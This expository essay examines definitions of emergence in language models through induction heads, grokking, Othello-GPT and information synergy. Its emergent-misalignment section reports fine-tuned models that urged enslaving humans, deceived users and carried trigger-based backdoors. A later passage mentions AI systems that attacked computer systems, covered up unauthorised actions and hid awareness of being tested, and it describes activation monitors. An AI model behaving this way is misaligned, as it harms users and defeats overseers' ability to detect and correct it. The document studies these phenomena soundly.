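Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training. To measure in-context learning, they took a model's loss on the 50th token of a passage and subtracted its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, and by 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means roughly that the model gives the right token one and a half times as much probability late in a passage as early in it. The difference then stayed about the same for the rest of training and was similar in small and large models. Induction heads formed during the same interval, and the change was large enough to show as a bump in the overall loss.

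In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Induction heads would cause both changes, whereas a general improvement in the models would explain only the first.

Under the definition by scale, whether in-context learning is emergent depends on how scale is measured. It is emergent if scale means training text, since models trained on less than 2.5 billion tokens have little of it and models trained on more than 5 billion have much more. If scale means parameters, it isn't emergent, because a small model with two layers does about as well as a large one. One-layer models never acquire it, however wide they are, because they have no earlier layer to hold a previous-token head.

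Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture. In the new design, each head could mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $k_j$ is the key at position $j$ and training sets the value of $\alpha$. This mixing does the job of the previous-token head. If induction heads are responsible for the improvement, one-layer models should now show it, and deeper models might show it earlier in training. Both happened.

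A survey like Wei and colleagues' would not have shown the change, because every GPT-3 model trained on 300 billion tokens and even the smallest had presumably gone through it in the first 2% of training. Whether in-context learning counts as emergent also depends on what the term means. Olsson and colleagues distinguish the fall in loss over a passage from success at a task given through a few examples. The fall in loss hardly varies with model size, but success at tasks often varies with it, as GPT-3's scores on addition do.

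Copying fitted the definition by predictability from parts fairly well before researchers discovered induction heads, because nobody had derived it from a model's weights. It no longer fits for small models built only from attention layers. Researchers can detect induction heads with a mathematical test on the weights, and removing those heads eliminates almost all in-context learning. Someone with such a model's weights could now predict, without running it, that it will continue a repeated string of random tokens.

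The weights of large models are much harder to analyse, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does when the model reads a repeated random sequence. Researchers therefore have to run the model on a copying task to find the heads, which means they are not predicting copying from the model's parts.

The evidence about what the heads do is also weaker in large models. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their full-scale models, and they had only about 15 saved copies of each to show that the heads and the improvement appeared together. At that point the models might, for example, learn to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational.

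### Modular addition

The explanation of modular addition is much more complete. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer with roughly 230,000 parameters to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again from 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the $113 \times 113 = 12{,}769$ possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network soon got all its training examples right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

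From the weights of the finished network, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2. The network does something similar with 113 positions and five clocks that run at different speeds:

1. For each clock $k$, it turns the input $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and does the same with $b$. The five values of $k$ are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
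2. Its attention heads and neurons multiply and combine these numbers to get the position of the sum on each clock, using the standard trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of two angles added together.
3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score of about

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where the $\alpha_k$ are fixed weights, and the answer with the highest score wins.

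For the right answer, every cosine is 1. A single clock would leave almost no margin for error, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. Five clocks separate the answers better. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5, and an answer one too high scores about −2.

Sums of these cosines account for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. The loss rose sharply when Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the outputs, but fell by 70% when they removed everything else, so the parts of the output that the explanation leaves out were making the network's performance slightly worse.

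They then measured two other losses at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five frequencies in the outputs. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they remove only those five frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
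| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was building a clock-like mechanism for addition while its test loss stayed flat. It got better at unseen sums only once weight decay, a part of the training algorithm that shrinks weights, had begun to remove the memorised answers. The jump in the score was real, but it came at the end of a gradual change in the weights.

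The network's size never changes, so the ability can't be compared across parameter counts. Nanda and colleagues count extra training steps as a kind of scaling, and on that view the ability is emergent because it is absent at 9,000 epochs and present at 14,000. The result depends heavily on the training setup. The networks did not grok at all without weight decay or something similar. When they had enough training examples, training and test loss fell together, with no delay.

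Under the definition by predictability from parts, the network's success on unseen sums was emergent until this analysis. It stopped being emergent only for networks that add in the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency (which would be 56 for sums that wrap around at 113). Changing the training settings also led networks to learn different circuits.

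How easily a network's behaviour can be predicted from its weights also depends on the mathematics researchers use to analyse it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) concerns networks that learned modular multiplication. Earlier researchers had looked for the frequencies that suit addition and found nearly all of them in use, which suggested a messier algorithm. With an analysis suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out. These networks turn multiplication into addition with logarithms. If numbers wrap around at 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with $2 = 3^2$ and $4 = 3^4$. Adding the exponents gives $2 \times 4 = 3^6 = 1$.

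### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. The model then argued that AI should enslave humans, acted deceptively and gave malicious advice in response to requests unrelated to programming. Researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues aims that conflict with what its developers or users want.

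According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effects did not appear in models trained on secure code or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. So practice at writing flawed code is not enough to cause them. They seem to depend on the assistant in the examples harming its user without saying so. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger, and those models were misaligned only when the trigger was present.

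Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that these fine-tuned models can still refuse plainly harmful requests. Their misalignment shows more in their answers to open-ended questions about power, harm or society.

Betley and colleagues found the effect while studying whether models can describe behaviours they have learned, and in slides for a talk they call it "a coincidental discovery". They had asked the model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, and it answered no. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) still describe the phenomenon as unexpected in a later *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

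Despite its name, emergent misalignment is a doubtful case of emergence by scale. Researchers found it by comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning, with no change in size. Size may have some influence, since the effects were strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. But other researchers have produced the same misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, using examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. To call the behaviour emergent by scale, someone would have to show that small models in one of these families don't acquire it at all from the same fine-tuning, not just that they acquire it more weakly.

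The experiments with bad advice also provide a clue to the mechanism. The researchers could cause the misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, a small trained correction to one of the model's weight matrices. If the original matrix is $W$, the corrected one is

$$W' = W + u v^{\top},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers. For an input $x$, the correction adds $(v \cdot x)\,u$ to the matrix's output. The size of this addition varies with the input, but it always lies along the same line, the one given by $u$. If $W$ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 25 million in $W$ itself.

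The original model could probably already give malicious answers, and the fine-tuning probably strengthened that tendency, since such a simple correction is unlikely to have taught it a whole set of malicious opinions. On this view, the model has learned from its training text to imitate many kinds of character, or personas, and examples of an assistant secretly harming its user make a malicious persona more likely. This would explain why an educational purpose prevents the effect, since the same code then suggests a different kind of author. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* adds evidence that a direction inside the model matters. Steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations (the numbers its neurons produce as it runs), can also induce the misalignment.

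*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead emphasises that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion from any further training can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on secure code did not have the same effect. The two accounts are compatible if safety training had suppressed a persona that the narrow fine-tuning then released. A model can also learn a harmful narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Soligo and others have studied fine-tuning methods that achieve this using a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

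Under the definition by predictability from parts, the behaviour was emergent when Betley and colleagues found it, and the later work has only partly changed that. A single direction can explain how a small correction has such a wide effect, but it doesn't let anyone predict which new datasets will push a model along it. Betley and colleagues wrote that a comprehensive explanation remained an open challenge.

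Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, have come closer to a forecast. A fine-tuned model gives much more misaligned answers to some questions than to others. Zhang and colleagues could predict alignment scores after the narrow fine-tuning from only the activations that each question produced in the models beforehand. The original models therefore already contained some information about which questions would get misaligned answers. But researchers presumably need scores from already misaligned models to learn how activations relate to scores. The method could improve a forecast for the next model, but nobody could have used it in 2024 to predict that emergent misalignment would occur at all.

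Sampling replies is also a less reliable way to predict a finished model's behaviour for the models with a trigger. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could collect thousands of ordinary replies and see no misalignment. A method that works from the weights could reveal something that sampling misses, even though sampling usually takes far fewer resources.

### Does explaining a behaviour amount to predicting it?

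If "hard to predict" means hard to predict with current methods, explaining a behaviour can make it no longer emergent, but only in the networks the explanation covers. Copying is no longer emergent in a two-layer model built from attention, but it may still be emergent in a frontier model that copies far better. Under the definition by scale, an explanation doesn't change whether a behaviour is emergent, because finding a mechanism doesn't change a model's test scores. The classification of in-context learning in one-layer models under that definition changed only when Olsson and colleagues trained models of a new design.

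An explanation found afterwards does allow some predictions. Anyone who knows how the clocks work can predict that the network will fail without frequency 14 and improve slightly without frequency 20. The network's perfect test score doesn't reveal either effect. But these predictions are about an existing network whose main behaviour is already known, and predicting that a behaviour will arise is much harder.

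Restricted loss begins to fall thousands of epochs before the network succeeds on unseen sums, but calculating it requires knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. Someone watching the network at epoch 5,000 could not have used it as a warning. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were in a few frequencies. This measure doesn't require knowing the final frequencies, but it rose sharply only during cleanup, when the jump was already under way. They acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

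Researchers have made more progress in explaining when induction heads form. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers on artificial data while holding some of their activations fixed throughout training. They identified three smaller circuits that interact to form an induction head. These circuits helped explain why the timing of the jump depends on the data.

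Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, obtained a formula for how long an induction head takes to appear during training. Using a modified Transformer and a minimal version of the task, they proved that training changes the weights within only 19 dimensions of the parameter space. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the head's appearance, and the time it took grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the time. At least in that simplified setting, someone could use this rule to predict the timing before training a network.

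Explanations can also guide the design of new networks. Olsson and colleagues predicted what mixing neighbouring keys would do before they tried it. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) applies the same approach to modular addition. If a network is slow to generalise because it can memorise answers without using clocks, a design that restricts it to clock-like solutions should let it skip the memorisation phase.

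All these forecasts take an explanation of a behaviour already observed and extend it to new networks, designs or data. None of them predicts from a network's parts a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for, as foreseeing emergent misalignment would have required. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting capabilities that arise in training or fine-tuning among the field's unsolved problems.

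The Alignment Research Center has a more exact test of whether people can predict a network from its parts. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes an explanation of a network as an estimate of its loss or accuracy, deduced from its structure rather than generalised from a sample of its outputs. If a network has to choose among ten numbers, someone who has not analysed it can estimate its accuracy at 10%, but this estimate is crude. A good estimate should be at least as close to the truth as one made by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. This test comes close to supplying the measure of difficulty that Holtzman and colleagues' definition lacks, at least for behaviours that can be scored.

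By this test, even very small networks are hard to predict. The center tried it on networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. Hilton says matching random sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be a major research breakthrough.

Full understanding is harder still. Hilton measures, in bits, how surprising a network's accuracy remains given the explanation, then adds how surprising any results the explanation relies on are. For full understanding, the total must not exceed the bits of optimisation used to select the network. The largest network in the collection that the center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

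These results support Holtzman and colleagues' view that the gap between parts and behaviour doesn't depend on scale. They also strengthen the objection that the definition is too broad, since even the accuracy of a 432-parameter network would count as emergent.

### How far explanations reach in frontier models

Anthropic's researchers discovered induction heads, and for years its interpretability team aimed to explain whole networks in similar detail. The team wanted to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking it into components and showing how they interact to produce behaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This would have made much of what a model does predictable from its parts, but a complete account has proved difficult. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within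 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

Part of the reason is urgency. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written reasoning may reveal less of what it is doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow, and investigators want to know why. Such investigations explain behaviour after it has happened. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment, but researchers have so far managed that kind of forecast mainly in small networks.

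Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and others on the team say they have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure practical progress. Nanda's involvement is significant because he did most of the work of reverse-engineering modular addition.

Some researchers are more optimistic about detailed explanations. A well-known neuron in an early image-recognition network responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Findings like this persuaded many people that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that researchers must untangle those concepts before they can study the networks. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that ordinary faults in the network's design and weak research tools were mostly to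 blame. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% of them were after improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If this is right, researchers have a much better starting point than many thought, but they would still have to work out what billions of understandable parts do together. Knowing what a neuron responds to is more informative than knowing its arithmetic rule, but no one could predict from either that training on insecure code will make a model malicious.

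A different approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used this method and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with other methods.

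Lindsey reports that translation of this kind is proving easier than fully explaining the model's mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on it, though they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These monitors read activations while the model is running and may show what it is about to do on a particular prompt, but they don't let anyone predict from its weights how it will behave on untried prompts.

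## Defining emergence by a simpler higher-level description

The output of a good cryptographic hash function is extremely hard to predict from the function's parts, but few people would call it emergent, which suggests that being hard to predict is not enough for emergence. SHA-256 turns a message of any length into 256 bits by repeatedly mixing the message's bits with simple operations such as addition. Someone who knows every operation still has to carry them all out to find the result, and changing one bit of the message flips about half the bits of the output. All anyone can say about the output as a whole is that it looks random.

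Holtzman and colleagues' one-sentence definition mentions only the difficulty of prediction, but the caption to the figure beside it also requires "recognizable patterns" at the upper level, which excludes the hash function. Their formula for a good behaviour doesn't exclude it, because the formula rewards short rules that predict a lot, and the hash function's own program is a short rule that predicts every output. The definition therefore needs the caption's requirement. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell make a similar requirement central to their definition.

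### Variables that make the detail unnecessary

For Krakauer and colleagues, a capability is emergent only if a few coarse-grained variables inside the system explain and predict it, so that nobody needs the low-level detail. They illustrate this with fluids. A litre of water contains about $3\times10^{25}$ molecules, and a simulation of all of them has to track the position and momentum of each. Fluid dynamics describes the same water with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. When water flows slowly and steadily through a round pipe, for instance, the volume that passes each second is

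$$Q = \frac{\pi r^4\,\Delta p}{8\,\eta\,\ell},$$

where $r$ is the pipe's radius, $\ell$ its length, $\Delta p$ the difference in pressure between its ends and $\eta$ the water's viscosity. Doubling the radius gives 16 times the flow. Two pipes with the same four quantities carry the same flow, even though their molecules are arranged differently.

In such cases the higher-level variables "screen off" the detail. If $V_t$ stands for those variables at time $t$ and $X_t$ for the complete low-level state, then

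$$P(V_{t+1}\mid V_t, X_t) = P(V_{t+1}\mid V_t).$$

Someone who knows $V_t$ can't improve the forecast by also learning $X_t$. This is a probabilistic version of the condition Israeli and Goldenfeld imposed when they coarse-grained cellular automata, and it holds only approximately in real systems. A hash has no useful $V_t$, because no summary of its bits halfway through the computation would help forecast the final bits.

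Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description | Many water molecules together behave as a fluid |
| Criticality | The organisation changes rapidly as one quantity varies | Iron loses its magnetism above a certain temperature |
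| Compression | The system itself uses a condensed representation | The brain condenses what the senses take in |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" from which it can build up its data | The five frequencies in the modular-addition network |
| Generalisation | What the system acquired for one task works on others | Neurons that map physical space also process non-spatial information |

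(They don't discuss modular addition, but it fits the fourth condition well.)

The list is looser than the rest of their argument. They say in one place that meeting one or more of the conditions is enough, and in another that coarse-grained variables are the minimum. A model could do well on a new task by memorising similar ones, which would look like generalisation but involve no such variables. The five conditions make more sense as kinds of evidence for a higher-level description than as separate ways to qualify as emergent.

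### Knowledge out and knowledge in

Water molecules are simple and alike, and the complexity of a wave comes from their interactions. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, much of the complexity comes from outside the system. A language model trains on an enormous amount of text, so an impressive output might merely reproduce structure already in that text.

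Emergence is still possible in a knowledge-in system. Evolution shaped how birds fly together, but the flock as a whole can avoid obstacles if each bird just keeps some distance from its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them. Anyone who claims emergence here has to describe both the rules that the individuals follow and the property of the group. Krakauer and colleagues require the same for claims about language models, so they don't accept evidence from outputs alone. A model that stored a separate internal counterpart for every detail of its training data might perform superbly without containing a simpler description of anything.

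Surprise is also weak evidence of emergence, because calling a capability surprising requires knowing what to expect from a model trained on the same text. Krakauer and colleagues point out that nobody knows how completely language describes the world. If the description is almost complete, a model could learn a great deal from it with no new organisation of its own. They also suggest that training may implicitly program a model to do tasks such as arithmetic.

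A jump in scores isn't enough to show emergence either. A computer program may fail until its author adds the final loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its success emergent. Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the comparison with phase transitions in physics. In physics, the quantity that varies is usually a single number, such as temperature, whereas "scale" on a graph of test scores stands for billions of interdependent weights, a vast body of text, or both.

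Krakauer and colleagues make the same point about double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as the model grows. This curve alone is not evidence of emergence, because simple statistical methods such as linear regression can produce it too. They find stronger evidence in unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on a type of neural network often used for images. At the peak of the error curve, the statistical pattern of the network's weights changed from one form to another. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because the change in performance came with a change in internal organisation.

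### The board inside Othello-GPT

Their main candidate among language models is a small Transformer that plays Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares all over the board.

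Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained their network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, and learned to predict the next one. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

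They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately to read some fact from a network's activations, here whether a given square is empty, black or white. Probes that could only add up weighted activations were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with a layer of neurons of their own were wrong only 1.7% of the time when reading from the network's best layer.

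As van Duijn and colleagues caution, a probe that complex might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the network, so training had evidently added something. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of the remaining doubt by testing whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The simplest kind of probe, which only adds up weighted evidence, could read the board this way with 99.6% accuracy. Converting "mine" to "black" also requires information about whose turn it is, and such a probe can't combine those two facts in the right way.

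A probe might be able to read a board from the activations even if the network doesn't use that board to predict moves. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Judged against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked even better on boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a vector to the activations.

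Krakauer and colleagues nevertheless say there is only weak evidence that the board representation causes the network's legal moves. That seems too harsh, since the editing experiments are direct evidence that it does. One complication is that Li and colleagues had to edit five layers in succession to get their best results. However, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also had some effect, and suggests that the network builds and uses the board representation gradually over several layers.

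A better reason for caution is that the board doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes predicted the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, and more often towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses more than one method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* likewise reports that the board affects predictions only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game. It also reports a readable board in a network with one layer and one attention head.

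### Do two routes to one board count as the same?

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. If the history of the game adds nothing to the network's predictions once the board is known, the network should predict the same legal moves whichever sequence the players followed. This is a direct test of the definition, and two networks with the same design gave different results.

Li and colleagues had also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games between strong human players. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes how Vafa and others tested both versions. The version trained on human games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random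 games did not have these problems. A probe could read the board from the human-trained version with about 90% accuracy, but that version's predictions also depended on how the game had reached its current position, so the board was not a sufficient description.

Critics have questioned whether even the better version represents the board simply. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue that the network works out the state of the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. One rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. This rule is often right, but later layers have to correct its mistakes.

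They found a similar patchwork in how the network chooses legal moves. Of the 1,036 arrangements of discs that can make some move legal, individual neurons in the three layers they examined detected about 75% almost perfectly. Switching off one such neuron in the middle layers typically lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves.

This objection is stronger against the claim that the network has found an elegant algorithm than against the claim that the board is a higher-level variable. The pressure of a gas is a useful variable even though molecules collide in countless different ways to produce it. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post adds that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when a computer runs it. If the checks all happened at once, as they do in a layer of a Transformer, the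 short program behind them would be hard to recognise. The question is then whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules, and nobody has shown that one could.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The models learned similar features of the board, and a method that needed no labelled boards recovered its layout with up to 99% accuracy. The result therefore isn't limited to one architecture, though this accuracy doesn't show that a model uses what it has learned. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its internal representation of the board and then using it to predict moves. Cao and colleagues summarise work that automatically matched neurons to logical rules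 about the board and found the neurons for trapping discs mostly in layers 5 and 6.

Cao and colleagues asked whether the activations reflect the rules of the game as well as the position. Simple probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, failed to trap a disc or belonged to the wrong player. A cruder measure, based on how far the activations shifted between moves, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing these activations changes the model's moves.

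For the network trained on random games, the evidence for a higher-level description is good but incomplete, since the board doesn't explain everything in the later stages. A comparable description is much harder to find in a commercial language model. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who reported in 2025 that, even in fairly simple cases, they could apparently describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This may be because of the researchers' tools or the models themselves. If the models are the reason, much of what they do won't meet this definition.

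### Synergy between the parts

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose a measurable condition for emergence. They say a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about the outcome that no part carries alone. They call this information synergy.

The simplest example is XOR, a rule that takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If the bits are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the result, but knowing both determines it. Together the two bits give one bit of information about the result, and all of it is synergy.

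To measure this in general, Riedl and Rosas divide the information that two parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about an outcome $Y$ into four amounts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S.$$

$R$ is redundant information, which is available from either part. $U_1$ is available only from the first part, $U_2$ is available only from the second, and $S$ is synergy. The first part alone gives $R+U_1$, and the second alone gives $R+U_2$. For XOR, both sums are zero. None of the four amounts can be negative, so $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are all zero and $S$ is 1.

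Most cases are less clear, because there are only three equations for four unknowns. Researchers have to choose a definition for one unknown before they can solve for the others. One example is AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1.

| Rule | Information from both bits | From either bit alone | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bits are always equal, and the result copies them | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 |
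| AND | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 or 0.31, depending on the definition |

A common choice is to set $R$ to the smaller of the two amounts of information that the parts give alone, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy for AND. Riedl and Rosas work through another method, which measures how much someone could reveal about the result without revealing anything about either bit, and get 0.31 bits. They accept that no single definition is best for every purpose.

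They describe three tests for a system that changes over time:

1. Take every pair of parts and measure how much synergy their present states have about their joint future. A typical value above zero means that the system has the capacity for emergence.
2. Choose a higher-level variable and test whether it predicts the system's future in a way that no individual part does.
3. Compare how well the higher-level variable $V$ predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it one at a time:

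$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1}).$$

A positive $\Psi$ is evidence of emergence, but a negative $\Psi$ is inconclusive. Suppose two bits change at random at every step, except that their XOR always stays the same. If $V$ is the XOR, it predicts its own future perfectly and neither bit alone predicts it at all, so $\Psi$ is 1. Now add ten more bits that are always equal to each other and never change, and let $V$ record both the XOR and their shared value. $V$ now gives two bits of information about its future, but the sum over individual bits counts the shared value ten times, so $\Psi$ is −8 even though the synergy in the first two bits is still there.

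The first test can miss patterns that involve more than two parts. If three bits change at random while their XOR stays the same, no pair of them gives any information about what comes next, so a test of pairs detects nothing. Testing larger groups soon becomes impractical. Riedl and Rosas say that the full calculation is intractable for six or more parts, and a language model has hundreds of attention heads. The measurements also need a lot of data, and simple estimates tend to overstate synergy.

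Urbina-Rodriguez and others applied the pairwise approach to attention heads in several families of language models. They recorded the size of each head's output at each token and ranked the heads by synergy and redundancy. Synergy was highest in the middle layers, and redundancy in the early and late ones. Untrained networks had no such pattern. Removing the more synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones, so the measure had found a property relevant to performance. But it did not identify the higher-level variables that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. The result could also depend on whether a researcher treats neurons, heads or whole layers as the parts. Riedl and Rosas say that theory doesn't settle this choice, and recommend checking that a result holds for more than one choice of parts.

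Synergy isn't the same as usefulness either. In an experiment by Riedl, ten AI agents each guessed a number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. Groups without special instructions showed strong synergy but little coordination. Synergy and redundancy predicted whether a group would succeed only in combination.

A hash also has plenty of synergy, because the whole message determines each bit of the output but no single bit of the message helps predict it. Riedl and Rosas call synergy a necessary condition for emergence, so they don't have to call a hash emergent, but a researcher who treated a positive result as proof would. A definition that excludes the hash must also require the parts to produce a pattern with a simpler description.

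### What the definition leaves out

Krakauer and colleagues' definition excludes most of what people have called emergent in language models. They think familiar words such as "learning" and "compression" describe nearly all of it adequately. They consider sharp improvements with scale, capabilities that models weren't specifically trained for, and internal models of the world, and conclude that the evidence is incomplete in every case. Because the definition excludes so much, it may seem to describe a different concept from the one people had in mind.

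A strict definition can be right even if few things meet it, and this one gives researchers something definite to look for. Other definitions are stricter. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (not the Wei of the 2022 survey), requires every position in a system to follow the same rule and respond only to its neighbours. No ordinary Transformer qualifies, because attention connects distant positions directly. Wei trained a cellular automaton with 18,658 parameters to judge whether arithmetic expressions were well formed, correcting only one cell of its grid. The other cells still formed a pattern that correlated at 0.71 with the table a standard parsing algorithm fills in. When Wei trained the same design on languages too simple to need such a table, the grid stayed almost flat.

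But incomplete evidence of emergence doesn't show that a model's behaviour is not emergent. If researchers find no higher-level variables in a model, there may be none, or the researchers may not have known what to look for. Li and colleagues' simplest probes failed to find the board because they were trained to identify black and white pieces. Krakauer and colleagues also don't say how much simpler a description has to be. Othello-GPT's board has 64 squares with three possible states each, while one layer of the network has 512 numbers for each move. The board is a simpler description, but the reduction is far smaller than that from molecules to the flow in a pipe.

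A more practical problem is that this definition requires access to a model's internals. Wei and colleagues surveyed several companies' models from published scores, which nobody could do with this definition. Most outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's weights, so they could neither make nor refute a claim that its behaviour is emergent.

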